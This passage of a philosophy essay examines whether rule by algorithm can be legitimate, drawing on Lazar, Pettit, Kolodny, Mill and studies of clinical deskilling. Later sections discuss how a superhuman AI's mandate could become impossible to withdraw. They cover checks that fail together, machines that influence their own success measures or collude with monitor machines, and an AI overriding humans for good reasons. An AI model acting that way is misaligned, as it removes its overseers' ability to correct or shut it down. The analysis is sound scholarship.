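Language models have made this last arrangement more plausible than it was when Danaher wrote. A taxpayer can show a model her audit letter, ask what each paragraph means and get help with a reply. This helps her understand the audit, but the model can explain only what the tax office discloses. If the office withholds its reasons, the model may offer a convincing guess instead.

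Governments can also be hard to understand without algorithms. Few taxpayers could explain their country's tax code, and few legislators read every page of the bills they vote on. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts, but calls this a compromise that we should overcome if we can. If the compromise doesn't make present governments illegitimate, some opacity must be tolerable, and Danaher needs a way to decide how much is too much. In a reply to Danaher, Chomanski holds that governments still have good reasons to rely on algorithmic support.

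### Who owes an explanation

Opacity is not always unjust. A minister who hides why she closed a hospital wrongs the public because she owes it her reasons, but nobody is wronged when a storm's path can't be fully explained. Volkov (2025) uses a similar distinction against Danaher in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards people use to judge human governments apply to them with less force.

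Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate. Susienka treats a machine's inability to take responsibility as a reason against letting it judge people, while in Volkov's paper a similar lack makes it harder to accuse the machine of breaking any duty.

The obvious reply is that the people who put the machine in charge do have duties. If a minister closes hospitals on the advice of software she can't explain, she has failed to give the public her reasons, and the software's lack of duties doesn't excuse her. This reply works as long as some human keeps ultimate control. If nobody does, there may be no one left with a continuing duty to explain, though the people who gave control away could still have wronged everyone who came after them.

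Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that whenever some people have power over others, we should ask what they use it for, how they use it and who they are. Good results can justify only what they use it for. The people in power must also follow proper procedures and have a right to that power, which in government means that the community has authorised them. Lazar explicitly rejects the view that competence alone gives a right to power.

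Lazar derives from this what he calls a publicity requirement, that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power properly. He imagines a town that agrees to appoint 100 litter constables, whom a computer picks at random and notifies in secret, leaving no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter. Even if he is one of the 100, you have no way of knowing, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. A government that relies on inscrutable software is in a similar position if nobody can establish what the software does or whether it stays within its mandate.

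These explanations are owed mainly to the political community. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* wanted an explanation of a single decision, but Lazar is more interested in whether the public can find out how the whole system works and who is accountable for it. He notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Even if a defendant got a correct decision and had no complaint, everyone else could still object that nobody had authorised the company to choose which idea of fairness to use.

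Publishing the code would not be enough, because most citizens can't read it. *Beyond transparency* warns that the public can still end up dependent on AI experts when algorithms are made transparent, or when people are told what they would have to change to get a different result. Lazar asks for less technical detail than Danaher does, since citizens need only enough to judge whether someone is exercising power properly. A machine could meet that standard if voters had approved its goals, auditors published its results and officials answered for both.

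Lazar's argument is thus compatible with letting machines decide individual cases under human rules. Lazar assumes that rulers need authorisation, so the argument won't persuade anyone who denies this.

### The instrumentalist reply

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to share in ruling others, just as a surgeon has no basic right to operate. In "Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy" (2003), he says that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On his view, if another form of government would protect people's lives and rights better, voters would have no claim to keep their power.

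Arneson's position applies Estlund's question to voters. When 60 percent of citizens vote to ban a drug, they use the police to control the other 40 percent, and the minority can ask what made the majority boss. An instrumentalist would answer that the majority should rule only if its rule has good results. This answer avoids the awkward claim that people are entitled to govern their neighbours badly. It also implies that a country could rightly abolish elections if doing so were certain to improve results slightly.

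Jason Brennan, another critic of democracy, accepts that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that a nutritionist may not force you to diet, even if she knows it would do you good. He relies instead on what he calls an "anti-authority tenet", roughly that people who are ignorant or unreasonable about politics should not have power over others. A defendant could object to a jury that slept through the evidence without claiming that any particular expert has a right to try him. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an electorate that knows almost nothing about what it is voting on.

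This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but it is only part of a case for giving machines power. It establishes that the sleeping jury should not decide, without establishing who should. A country could respond by educating its voters, or by letting a randomly chosen assembly study each question first. The tenet also applies to machines, so one that didn't know how people in remote villages live should not govern them.

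Brennan has proposed a statistical method similar to the machines that infer votes. Everyone would vote and take a short test of political knowledge, and analysts would then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed. The calculation adjusts for race, income and other traits, which answers part of Estlund's objection about biased groups, but it can't adjust for traits that nobody records. A party that chose the test questions could also change the result.

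Instrumentalists also have reason to be wary of machine rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) observes that government agencies are full of officials who disagree and resist, and that the American constitution relied on this friction to prevent tyranny. A president who wanted to deport lawful residents would need thousands of people to draw up lists and knock on doors, and some would refuse or warn the press. Software that replaced them might carry out the order within hours. A fair assessment of machine government would have to count this danger, even if it had not appeared in ten years of good results.

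### No neutral measure of success

An instrumentalist needs a way to score governments to show that a machine governs better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine governs one province for ten years and an elected council governs a similar one. Incomes rise by 30 percent and people live one year longer in the machine's province, while incomes rise by 18 percent and people live three years longer in the council's. The machine's province gained 12 more percentage points of income but two fewer years of life, so the machine did better only if an extra year of life is worth less than six percentage points of income.

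More data about the provinces will not show how much a year of life is worth. If the machine sets the value, it is judged by a standard it chose itself. If a panel of economists sets it, citizens can ask what gives the economists that authority. If voters set it, they keep control of the standard by which the machine governs, and the machine rules only as a hired manager does. Placani raises a related problem for Raz. People may be unable to tell whether a ruler helps them act on the right reasons when it is vague what those reasons are, and they may be unable to compare that help with the value of deciding for themselves.

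The problem would disappear if one government did better on everything. A machine that delivered 30 percent more income and three more years of life would beat a council that delivered 18 percent and one year, whatever positive values we gave to income and life. Nearly everyone also agrees that some results are terrible. Estlund himself lists war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide as evils that any reasonable standard would count. If machines reliably prevented famines that elected governments allowed, it would be perverse to reply that success has no neutral measure. But citizens of the losing province may value being able to dismiss the people who govern them. Counting this makes it much harder for a machine to win on everything, but leaving it out assumes that instrumentalists are right.

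Even with an agreed measure, we would need enough cases to judge by. Bail courts provide quick results on thousands of defendants, but a country might face only two serious epidemics in forty years, has no identical country to serve as a control, and may not know for a generation whether a new pension system was wise. The 2,000 clinics could therefore provide good evidence that a machine should plan clinics, but very little about whether it should decide on war or rewrite the constitution. Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, doubts that algorithms could take over the whole political process as efficiently as people promise or with the legitimacy it would need. A government acting on the available evidence could hand over clinic planning first, under a standard that voters had approved, and take it back if the results got worse.

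## Equality, domination and delegation that can be withdrawn

A government that can take clinic planning back from a machine can limit the damage if the results get worse. Some philosophers would want it to keep that power even if the results stayed good, because they think the wrong of being ruled lies in the relation between ruler and ruled. Niko Kolodny and Thomas Christiano object to some people standing above others, while Philip Pettit objects to anyone living under a power they don't control. Both objections usually apply to the same governments, but when the ruler is a machine, one can apply without the other.

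### Nobody above anybody else

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that people have a claim against standing beneath others in a social hierarchy, and that this claim explains much of what they care about in politics, including democracy and the rule of law. Caste and slavery are the clearest violations. But having less power than somebody doesn't always make you their inferior. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) lists factors that Kolodny thinks make a difference in power less objectionable, such as being brief, narrow or easy to escape. A swimming teacher can order an adult pupil out of the pool, but only during the lesson, and the pupil can find another teacher.

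Nobody can escape the state so easily. Kolodny thinks its officials can still avoid becoming superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, answer to citizens and give all citizens an equal opportunity to influence what they do. With equal influence, a citizen who dislikes a law can't complain that she is subject to it because somebody else had more say. (Kolodny leaves open whether officials who meet the other conditions must also meet this one, so his support for democracy is less firm than it first appears.)

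In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano adds that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about what is good, and each tends to understand their own interests better than other people's, so a law that lawmakers sincerely think fair may look to others like a law for the lawmakers' benefit. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can see, whatever they think of the resulting law.

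### A ruler who is nobody

Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be anyone's superior. He thinks it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person beneath a collective body such as the state. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, extend the point to automated systems, with a result that defenders of human supremacy may not expect:

1. Part of what is wrong with being ruled is standing beneath another person.
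2. An automated system is not a person, so nobody can stand beneath it in this sense.
3. So when a system takes over an official's decision, it removes a possible superior without adding one.

A driver may flatter the traffic officer who stops her, but she has no reason to flatter a red-light camera. Kolodny himself sees an advantage in living under old laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past", because nobody has social relations with dead legislators. He also accepts that a lottery can be a fair way to choose conscripts. Nobody has any influence over the draw, so everyone's influence is equal. By the same reasoning, a machine that nobody instructs might be less objectionable than a parliament that listens mainly to rich donors.

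Christiano's version is harder to satisfy because people must be able to see that they are treated as equals. A lottery passes, since anyone can understand it. A machine that weighs the interests of ten million people by a method they can't follow would fail, even if it treated them all as equals.

Removing human superiors also leaves in place any hierarchy that the rules themselves create. A machine that faithfully applied the laws of a caste society would keep the lower castes where they were. Some philosophers think a system can dominate people without any particular person doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who, by putting the regime's slogans in his shop window, both submits to the system and helps to spread it.

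Sparks and Jayaram's own reservation is that people can criticise a machine but can't meaningfully resent it as they can a judge. Citizens are on more equal terms with the officials who judge them when they can resent those officials, whereas in a caste system the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. They are unsure how much this matters, because citizens, unlike spouses, don't need to care about each other's attitudes, so criticism may be enough.

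### Which humans have the last word

One objection to this is that somebody builds, owns or instructs every machine. Kolodny says that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and the same may be true of a machine. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that won't let its user buy meat because its built-in standards forbid it, so she is living by standards that other people chose. This is true even if nobody at the company has heard of her.

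Sparks and Jayaram reply that general rules are better than personal decisions even when a self-interested ruler writes them, because people at least know what to expect and don't have to seek the ruler's favour. But they admit this isn't enough. If a bank uses software to reject a customer who had no say in its rules and can't contest the result, the software merely carries out the bankers' will.

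"Human supremacy" does not specify which humans are supreme. Suppose a machine governs ten million people and does whatever its company's five directors tell it. Humans then have the final say on everything, but only the directors have any share in it. By Kolodny's standard, this is worse than being governed by a machine that nobody instructs. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar criticism of existing technology companies, whose executives can influence elections through their algorithms faster than states can hold them to account.

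An obedient machine strengthens the people who direct it. Michael Livermore, the law professor who wrote The Regulatory Review's essay on the limits of algorithmic governance, uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher does, only for algorithms that support institutions in which people still argue and resist. He calls a system that has lost this resistance an "algoarchy". In such a system, the state becomes more powerful while fewer people control it. Keeping a human in each loop wouldn't prevent this if the humans were isolated workers who clicked "approve" all day.

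Albania's government announced that an AI avatar would choose suppliers for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible in a country with a serious corruption problem, but he also sees a political drawback. Officials sometimes use contracts to bring a neglected community into public life or to build an alliance against the governing coalition, and software designed to stop favouritism may also prevent these uses.

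Officials sometimes resist good orders. In the American South they delayed the desegregation of schools, and an obedient machine would have admitted Black pupils sooner. Livermore's argument is best understood as one for insurance. A country that keeps officials who can refuse orders will sometimes lose good policies, but it gains protection against a government that gives terrible orders.

If only a few people can instruct the machine, they stand above everyone else. Letting nobody instruct it avoids that inequality, but then nobody can correct it. To avoid both problems, the people the machine governs must control it together, which is close to what Pettit requires of any government.

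### A kind master is still a master

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. A slave whose master let him do as he liked was still a slave, because he needed the master's permission. Pettit therefore defines domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. An employee whose boss could sack her for her political opinions depends on his goodwill, even if the boss lets her say what she likes.

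For Pettit, a person is free if she is secure enough in her important choices, such as where to live and whom to associate with, to look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He illustrates his disagreement with Kolodny using Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, Torvald could end Nora's inferiority by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting his power. On Pettit's account, only a change in the law or in custom could free her, and she could be dominated without knowing it.

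If this is right, solving the problem of making an AI benevolent would not solve the problem of being ruled by one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, discusses an argument to this effect by Robert Sparrow, who compares people under a friendly superintelligent machine to pets with kind owners:

1. Nobody is free while another agent can interfere in their choices and they have no control over it.
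2. A superintelligent machine could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
3. So people who lived under such a machine would be unfree, even if it only ever helped them.

The second premise fails if a machine cannot be the right kind of agent. Sparks and Jayaram say that automated systems have no will and so can't dominate anyone, though they make an exception for very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. Pettit defines an agent broadly, as any system that reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He applies this definition to people, companies and committees. An AI that forms its own plans seems to fit it much better than a red-light camera does. Pettit adds that a dominating agent must know that it has the power to interfere.

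Luck accepts that a friendly machine would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Many people would welcome a perfectly good God, although they could never overthrow one, and children would be worse off if their parents had no power over them. Luck also imagines that humanity, spoiled by new technology, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. He thinks a machine that could step in would then be better than one that had to obey. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

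The example of the aliens shows that freedom can be outweighed, but not that the people in it are free. It works only because Luck stipulates that the machine would interfere for good reasons, and people want control over their rulers largely because they can't be sure of their rulers' reasons. Children are also a poor comparison, since they grow up and leave home. Luck himself says he isn't confident that a friendly machine would be the right kind of ruler.

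Lazar doubts Pettit's ideal for a different reason. He thinks eliminating every power to interfere is neither possible nor desirable, and he would rather ask how likely interference is. Suppose one slave's master has a 1 percent chance of turning cruel and another's has a 30 percent chance. Pettit can say that the second master is more worrying, but he thinks both slaves have a further complaint that doesn't depend on the odds. Lazar would explain that complaint by appealing to equality and to a people's right to govern itself. He regards democracy as a means of protecting individual liberty, but as part of what equality and self-government are. A very reliable machine might therefore protect liberty as well as a democracy does and still leave people without equality or self-government.

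### Whether ultimate control is enough

Pettit accepts that every state interferes in people's lives, and asks whether citizens share control over how it does so. A state dominates them if it can stop them from leaving, treat like cases differently as it pleases, or choose the laws without regard to what they think. Constitutions can remove the first two powers by letting people leave and by requiring general, public laws that independent courts enforce. Limiting the third requires that citizens can vote rulers out and that any person or group can challenge a decision in court, in the media or in the streets.

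None of this requires a human to decide each case. Suppose a machine decides every disability claim in a country under rules that parliament has debated and published. A claimant can challenge a refusal, a court can order changes, and parliament can end the arrangement. Pettit's test asks whether a woman whose claim fails has reason to regard the refusal as "tough luck" and not as the result of somebody's hostility. The refusal passes if the system would have produced it without any hostility. That is hard to establish for a human official, but auditors can rerun her claim with a different name and address.

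Case-by-case control by humans may even do worse on this test. Sparks and Jayaram consider a police officer who may search anybody on "reasonable suspicion". Pettit would tolerate the officer's discretion if citizens had an equal say in the law, could contest the search and had good reason to trust the police. Sparks and Jayaram think the people he searches still depend on his will, and that a machine with fixed criteria would free them from it. They have a point, although somebody still has to choose the criteria, and people can only contest a search after it has happened.

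But a power to switch the machine off doesn't meet Pettit's standard if the wrong people hold it. If only a minister can switch it off, claimants depend on the minister. If only a majority of voters can, a small group of disabled people may depend on the majority's goodwill. Ultimate control meets the standard when citizens share it equally and each can contest what the machine does to her. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a second automated system could hear these challenges. That might work if whoever runs the first system doesn't control the second and humans can change both.

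### Central banks and constitutional courts

Democracies already give great power to bodies that voters don't elect. A central bank can raise mortgage costs across the country, and a constitutional court can strike down a law that parliament passed unanimously. Few citizens could do either job. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks as its main example of how a public can hold experts to account without sharing their expertise.

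| What makes the mandate revocable | Central bank | Constitutional court |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can judge its work | Others measure inflation, and legislators have economists of their own | Lawyers study its published opinions and dissents |
| It must explain itself | It publishes minutes and testifies to parliament | It gives written reasons |
| Someone can replace its members | Politicians appoint new governors | Politicians usually appoint new judges |
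| Someone can change its powers | Parliament, by ordinary law in many countries | Those who can amend the constitution |
| Others can do the job | Economists from elsewhere | Other judges and lawyers |
| It cannot resist by force | It commands no police | It relies on others to enforce its rulings |

Governments use these powers. New Zealand's parliament added an employment goal to its central bank's mandate in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Courts are harder to overrule. After the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, it took Americans until 1913 to amend the constitution to allow one, though the court had no means of preventing the amendment.

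A machine that plans clinics could meet most of these conditions. Health officials could count the patients, the planners could publish their reasons for the standard it uses, and parliament could buy a different machine or rehire human planners. The comparison would no longer hold if nobody could judge the machine's work, or if nobody could replace it.

### How a mandate becomes impossible to withdraw

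Dependence on a machine can make the legal power to shut it down useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine runs a country's ambulances and that its faults cause 40 more deaths a year than a better system would. Shutting it down and building that system would disrupt the service and cause 500 deaths. The faults would cause only 400 over ten years, so a sensible parliament that looks that far ahead leaves the machine alone. If the country had kept a trained reserve staff and the change would cause only 50 deaths, the better system would prevent that many in 15 months. The harm done by switching therefore determines how much bad government people have to put up with, and reserve staff are useful even if they are never called on, as long as they can still do the job.

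A machine may also act faster than a parliament can withdraw its authority. If repealing a law takes six weeks, a machine that decides 5,000 benefit claims a day could decide another 210,000 in that time. Most of those decisions can be reversed, though a family may have lost its home by then. A machine that launches missiles or sells a country's reserves could do irreversible harm before anyone called a vote. Parliament could limit how much the machine may do in a day, or authorise an official to suspend it at once and explain afterwards.

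Citizens also need a way to act together. In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down simply by withholding the taxes and obedience he depended on. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because each subject can safely stop only if she expects the others to stop too, and they have no plan that would give them that expectation. People who relied on a machine for their pensions would be in the same position, even if the machine could do nothing without their cooperation.

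One remedy is a mandate that ends on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. The Roman republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but only for six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost points out that dictators like him lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them for refusing. Twentieth-century governments often kept their emergency powers long after the emergency ended. An expiry date does little unless people already have the means to remove the ruler.

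### When nobody can judge the ruler

Rost considers what happens when the gap in understanding becomes very large. He imagines a machine that far surpasses humans but holds only a limited mandate, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Humans can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. He then applies six tests:

| Test | What goes wrong | Rost's verdict |
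|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level able to make them) | Its mandate keeps growing | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
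| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | Might improve with technology |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Nobody can yet guarantee it | Might improve with technology |

The first verdict depends on a distinction between reasons that are hidden and reasons that no human could follow. Company secrecy or poor tools can hide a machine's reasons, and people may be able to fix that. But if the machine is better than humans because it reasons in ways they can't, they could inspect all of its reasoning and still not understand it.

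Rost finds that the usual checks stop being independent. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of abuses, independently of one another. Of 1,000 abuses, only eight get past all three. But if all three checks depend on the same ability to understand the machine, they may miss the same 200, and adding a fourth check of that kind would make no difference.

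The mandate could also grow without the machine seizing anything. Legislators who saw it succeed might gradually give it more to do, through votes that were each reasonable. In a crisis it might act beyond its powers and win approval afterwards. And since problems seldom fall within a single department, there would often be a truthful case for extending its mandate to a neighbouring area.

Formal limits may not hold this back. Under EU rules, if enough national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to the member states, the European Commission must review it. Twelve objected in 2012, the first time objections reached the threshold of one third of the votes. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that the objections were the reason, and it could have kept the proposal under the rules.

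Rost anticipates the objection that his result is circular, since he defines a ruler that people can't understand and then applies theories that require them to understand their rulers. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair answer to the charge that the tests are biased against everything. But the two failures he thinks need new theory follow largely from how he describes the machine, so we can learn little from them about a machine whose work people can still check.

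People can also judge some results without understanding how anyone achieved them, as the farmer by the river could see which flood warnings came true. Rost doubts that this would be enough in government, because a machine that understood people's measures of success better than they did could influence those measures, and only the machine might be able to detect whether they still tracked what people cared about. He suggests confining such a machine to matters where people can judge the outcome, and having several machines with different goals check one another. Using several would reduce dependence on a single system, but if one company trained them all on similar data, they might make the same mistakes, and people who couldn't understand any of them would have trouble telling agreement from collusion.

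## What people lose when they stop deciding

The next objection concerns the people who used to make the decisions, rather than what a machine might do to the people it decides about. It applies even if the machine makes every decision well.

### A good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked a common saying of his time, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He first pointed out that this despot would need accurate reports from every district and would have to supervise every branch of government in a 24-hour day. Mill thought hardly anyone could do this, but he assumed it for the sake of argument. A machine might make the assumption more realistic.

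Mill then asked what would become of a "mentally passive people" whose affairs somebody else managed perfectly. His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Few people think hard about a subject unless their thinking might have some practical effect.
2. Under a good despot, what ordinary people think about public affairs has no effect.
3. So they stop thinking about public affairs, and in time they stop caring about them.
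4. A country whose people have stopped thinking and caring declines, however well its ruler governs.

He made some exceptions, for people like scholars and officials and for the practical sense needed to run a household. But he expected most people to retreat into money and amusement. He even thought that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy. In his view, the Romans put up with Tiberius's cruelty because nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had broken their spirit.

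A despot could try to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils. Mill replied that public opinion would then sometimes turn against the despot. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or eventually lose to it. A machine that gave way whenever the public insisted would likewise leave humans with ultimate control.

Mill's argument is partly instrumentalist, because he judges a government partly by whether it improves its people. It therefore depends on whether people decline when others decide for them. His evidence was that free states such as Switzerland and the Greek cities had prospered more than the despotisms around them, but they also differed in size, trade and much else. Mill also thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered less civilised, and he spent most of his career at the East India Company,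 which ruled much of India. Someone could use the same excuse to put all of humanity under a much wiser machine.

### Three claims about deciding

The American philosopher John Dewey held in a 1937 essay that every mature person must take part in forming the values by which people live together, both for the general welfare and for their own full development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* explains that, for Dewey, people become the individuals they are by engaging in their society's institutions. He wanted democracy in industry as well as in government, so on his view a factory worker who could vote but had no say at work would still lack some of the participation she needed to develop fully. A gang of thieves can learn together, so learning together is not enough to make a society good. As *democracy as education, education for democracy* points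 out, Dewey's ideal also requires people to care about everyone's interests, which is a separate moral principle.

Susienka uses Dewey to argue that outsourcing high-stakes decisions degrades the people who outsource them, as well as the people judged. If AI infers citizens' wishes from their data and acts on them, she expects citizens to stop feeling responsible for their society. People who come to believe they have nothing to contribute treat themselves with less respect than their dignity demands.

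She makes a related point about judges, drawing on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding. Whoever applies a law to a particular person has to consider whether it is a good law. A judge who must sentence a teenager to 20 years for carrying a parcel of drugs may begin to doubt the law and say so in public. A machine could apply the same law a thousand times without anyone having to look at what the law does.

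Susienka's argument combines three claims:

- Deciding is valuable in itself.
- Deciding develops abilities that people need.
- A moral conclusion that someone accepts on trust lacks something it would have if they understood it.

Suppose a town lets a machine set its budget. The machine always chooses well, and it explains its choices so clearly that every resident sees why they are right, so nobody has to take them on trust. The residents also keep practising on imaginary budgets, so they may lose none of their abilities. Anyone who still objects to this arrangement must think that deciding is valuable in itself.

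### Whether deciding is valuable in itself

This is easy to believe about a person's own life but harder about public affairs, because most people already decide few public matters. A British voter helps choose a government every four or five years and may never sit on a jury, but nobody thinks she has less dignity than a cabinet minister. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a sign of how little people trust each other, and she may be right, but it would be strange to say that those who answered yes had degraded themselves.

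Mill could accept much of this reply. He wanted supreme power to rest with the whole community, but thought it enough for each citizen to perform a public function "at least occasionally". British voters each do very little, but together they can dismiss the government, which a good despot's subjects cannot do. So the reply shows that people can keep their dignity while delegating almost every decision, but not that they could keep their standing as equals, with a say in government, if they gave up the power to take the decisions back.

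The claim gives officials no reason to keep deciding about other people. A man shouldn't spend longer in prison so that a judge can keep doing work she finds deeply meaningful. If she owes him a human decision, it is because of what he is entitled to, not because she benefits from deciding.

Another reply is that people could spend the time they save on something better. Mill looked down on lives devoted to private interests, but someone who runs a choir or a union branch also has to settle quarrels and weigh other people's wishes against her own. Dewey would have counted that as part of democracy. But this reply is hard to combine with the one about how little most people decide, because a citizen who spends ten hours a year on politics would gain only ten hours by giving it up. Judges, doctors and officials would gain most of the time saved.

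### Whether people lose skills they stop using

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare how the doctors did without it before and after they got used to it.

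| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors who had the AI's help found no more cancers than they had found by themselves a few months earlier. The AI improved only on the doctors' reduced rate. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre imagined someone asking "who cares if more cancer is identified", and took the results to mean that AI still finds more cancers overall.

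The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many colonoscopies as before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres with the highest rates at the start saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

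A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors kept none of their gain once they stopped using AI.

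The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, but their trial doesn't rule out a lasting one. The estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had also been practising for well over a year between the first phase and the last, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

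Other evidence is just as mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls the loss of skill a "signal" that nobody has yet demonstrated. Its search found only the Polish study, although the Norwegian trial had appeared in June.

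Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British specialists read breast scans with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical specialist found it 39 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the same cancers without AI. The specialists still had the skill to find these cancers unaided, but they looked less carefully when they had AI.

Outside medicine, *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites a study in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were worse at auditing than others with similar experience. In another study, students who had written feedback on each other's work with prompts from an AI wrote shorter and vaguer comments once the prompts were gone. Buijsman and colleagues also worry about lost confidence, because a doctor who no longer trusts her own judgement may fail to overrule a machine even when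 she can see that it is wrong.

### When a lost skill matters

Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned about people losing the ability to make decisions and form their own values than about people losing skills such as coding. They accept that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may be no worse off if she writes better code with AI. People have lost many skills without much harm. For example, few can do long division as quickly as their grandparents could.

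Whether a lost skill matters depends partly on how often people have to work without the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they have AI, 35 percent with it, and 22 percent without it once they have come to rely on it. If the AI is out of order for a fraction *f* of the time, they find adenomas in 35 − 13*f* percent of patients. That is higher than the original 28 percent unless the AI is out of order more than about 54 percent of the time. The real Polish figures are less encouraging, because doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had AI and 25.3 percent with it, so the rate was lower even when the AI was working.

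Skills also matter if people need them to check the machine or take over from it, and they will need them for that if they want to remain able to withdraw its authority to decide.

Finding polyps is very different from judging a government, so these studies are weak evidence about whether Mill was right. Jury service is a closer test. In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002), John Gastil, Eugene Deess and Philip Weiser compared court records with voting records in Washington state. Criminal jurors who reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than people whose service ended without one. This fits Mill's view that deciding public matters makes people care about them. But voting more often doesn't show that people judge better, and most citizens of healthy democracies have never sat on a jury.

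### Practice at a defendant's expense

Even if human judges lose their skill without practice, that doesn't mean they should practice on defendants. In the invented parole example, the machine errs in 12 percent of cases and the board in 20 percent. If the prison service gives the board 100 of every 1,000 cases for practice, it should expect 128 errors (108 by the machine and 20 by the board) instead of 120. A prisoner who stays locked up because his case went to the board for practice can fairly complain that the service used him as a means.

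Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate on real patients, but they supervise the trainees and ask the patients for consent, and without trainees there would soon be no surgeons. A parole service could come close to this by having the board decide only the cases of prisoners who ask for it. Some would ask, perhaps because they want a human to hear them, and deciding their cases would keep the board in practice with the prisoners' consent.

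Judges could also practise on closed cases without affecting defendants. But Mill argued that people seldom think hard about something when their thinking will have no effect, so a judge who knows that nobody will act on her answer may soon write it carelessly. Airline pilots take simulators seriously, but that may be because they also fly real planes.

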